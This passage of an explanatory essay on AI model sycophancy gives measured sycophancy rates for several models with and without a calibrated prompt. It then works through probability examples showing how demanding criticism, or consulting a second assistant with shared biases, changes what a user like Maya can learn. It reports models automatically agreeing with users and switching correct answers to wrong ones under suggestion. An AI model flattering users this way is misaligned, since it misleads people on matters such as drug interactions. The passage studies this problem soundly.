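| Model | Sycophancy without the prompt | Sycophancy with the calibrated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
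| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

With the calibrated prompt, the models withheld due validation in at most 2 of 110 cases. A blunter "factual" prompt reduced sycophancy further, to about 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that model withheld due validation in 41.8% of cases. The researchers tuned the calibrated prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so a prompt that a user writes herself will probably work less well.

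An assistant that always objects is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because it objects whether the user is right or wrong. Most instructions won't go that far, but they can have a similar effect. Suppose Maya's request for criticism makes the assistant agree automatically in 10% of conversations, object automatically in 50%, and answer frankly in 40%. If it agrees with her, her credence should rise from 0.6 to 0.83. If it objects, her credence should fall only to 0.49, whereas an objection from the original flatterer would have lowered it to 0.14. The assistant is frank as often as before, but her instruction has made its approval more informative and its warnings much less so. That makes the assistant less useful to someone worried about drug interactions.

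Plutarch's warning about false frankness applies here too. If Maya demands three criticisms of her letter, she will get three, but they may be about trivial things like commas. So telling the assistant to be critical does not by itself restore any condition of knowledge. It can remove some automatic agreement, but Maya still has to find out whether the objections depend on what she wrote. She could test this by asking for criticism of a letter she knows is good and seeing whether the assistant is just as severe.

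### Asking a second assistant

Other users compare assistants or switch to a competitor. In principle, a second opinion is the most powerful method. If two frank sources are each right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, which would raise Maya's credence from 0.6 to 0.99.

Two models that developers trained in similar ways on similar text are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose each model is still right nine times in ten, but in 5% of cases a misleading source in the shared training data causes both to make the same mistake. If the rest of their errors are independent, both are wrong about 5.3% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if all their errors were independent. Both are right about 85% of the time, so they are about 16 times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong, which is less than double the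 ratio of 9 for one model alone. Checking one model against another with exactly the same faults would be like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

If Maya tells both assistants what she thinks, they also share the tendency to agree with her. Suppose the same features of her message trigger automatic agreement from both, in the same 60% of conversations. Even if their errors are independent when they answer frankly, they are only about 1.5 times as likely to both agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong, which is hardly more than the ratio for one assistant.

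No study described here measures how independent the mistakes of different assistants are, but there are signs that assistants share weaknesses. Parikh's 106 models came from more than twenty vendors, and all but one became more agreeable when the user stated a decision. Seo and colleagues found that most of their models failed on certain questions. When they asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is and suggested a wrong answer, 84% of the responses across all 14 models and 21 wordings changed from right to wrong. This may be partly because some suggested answers to such questions were merely too broad or too narrow, such as "reptile" for a snake.

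A second assistant can still catch errors that the first made by chance, as long as Maya asks it her question from scratch. If she pastes in the first answer and asks whether it is right, she gives the second assistant an opinion to follow. Seo and colleagues found that models gave less weight to an answer credited to ChatGPT than to one credited to other outside sources, but the ChatGPT answer still influenced them. For independent confirmation, she would do better to phone the pharmacy, name the two medicines and let the pharmacist answer before she says what she thinks.
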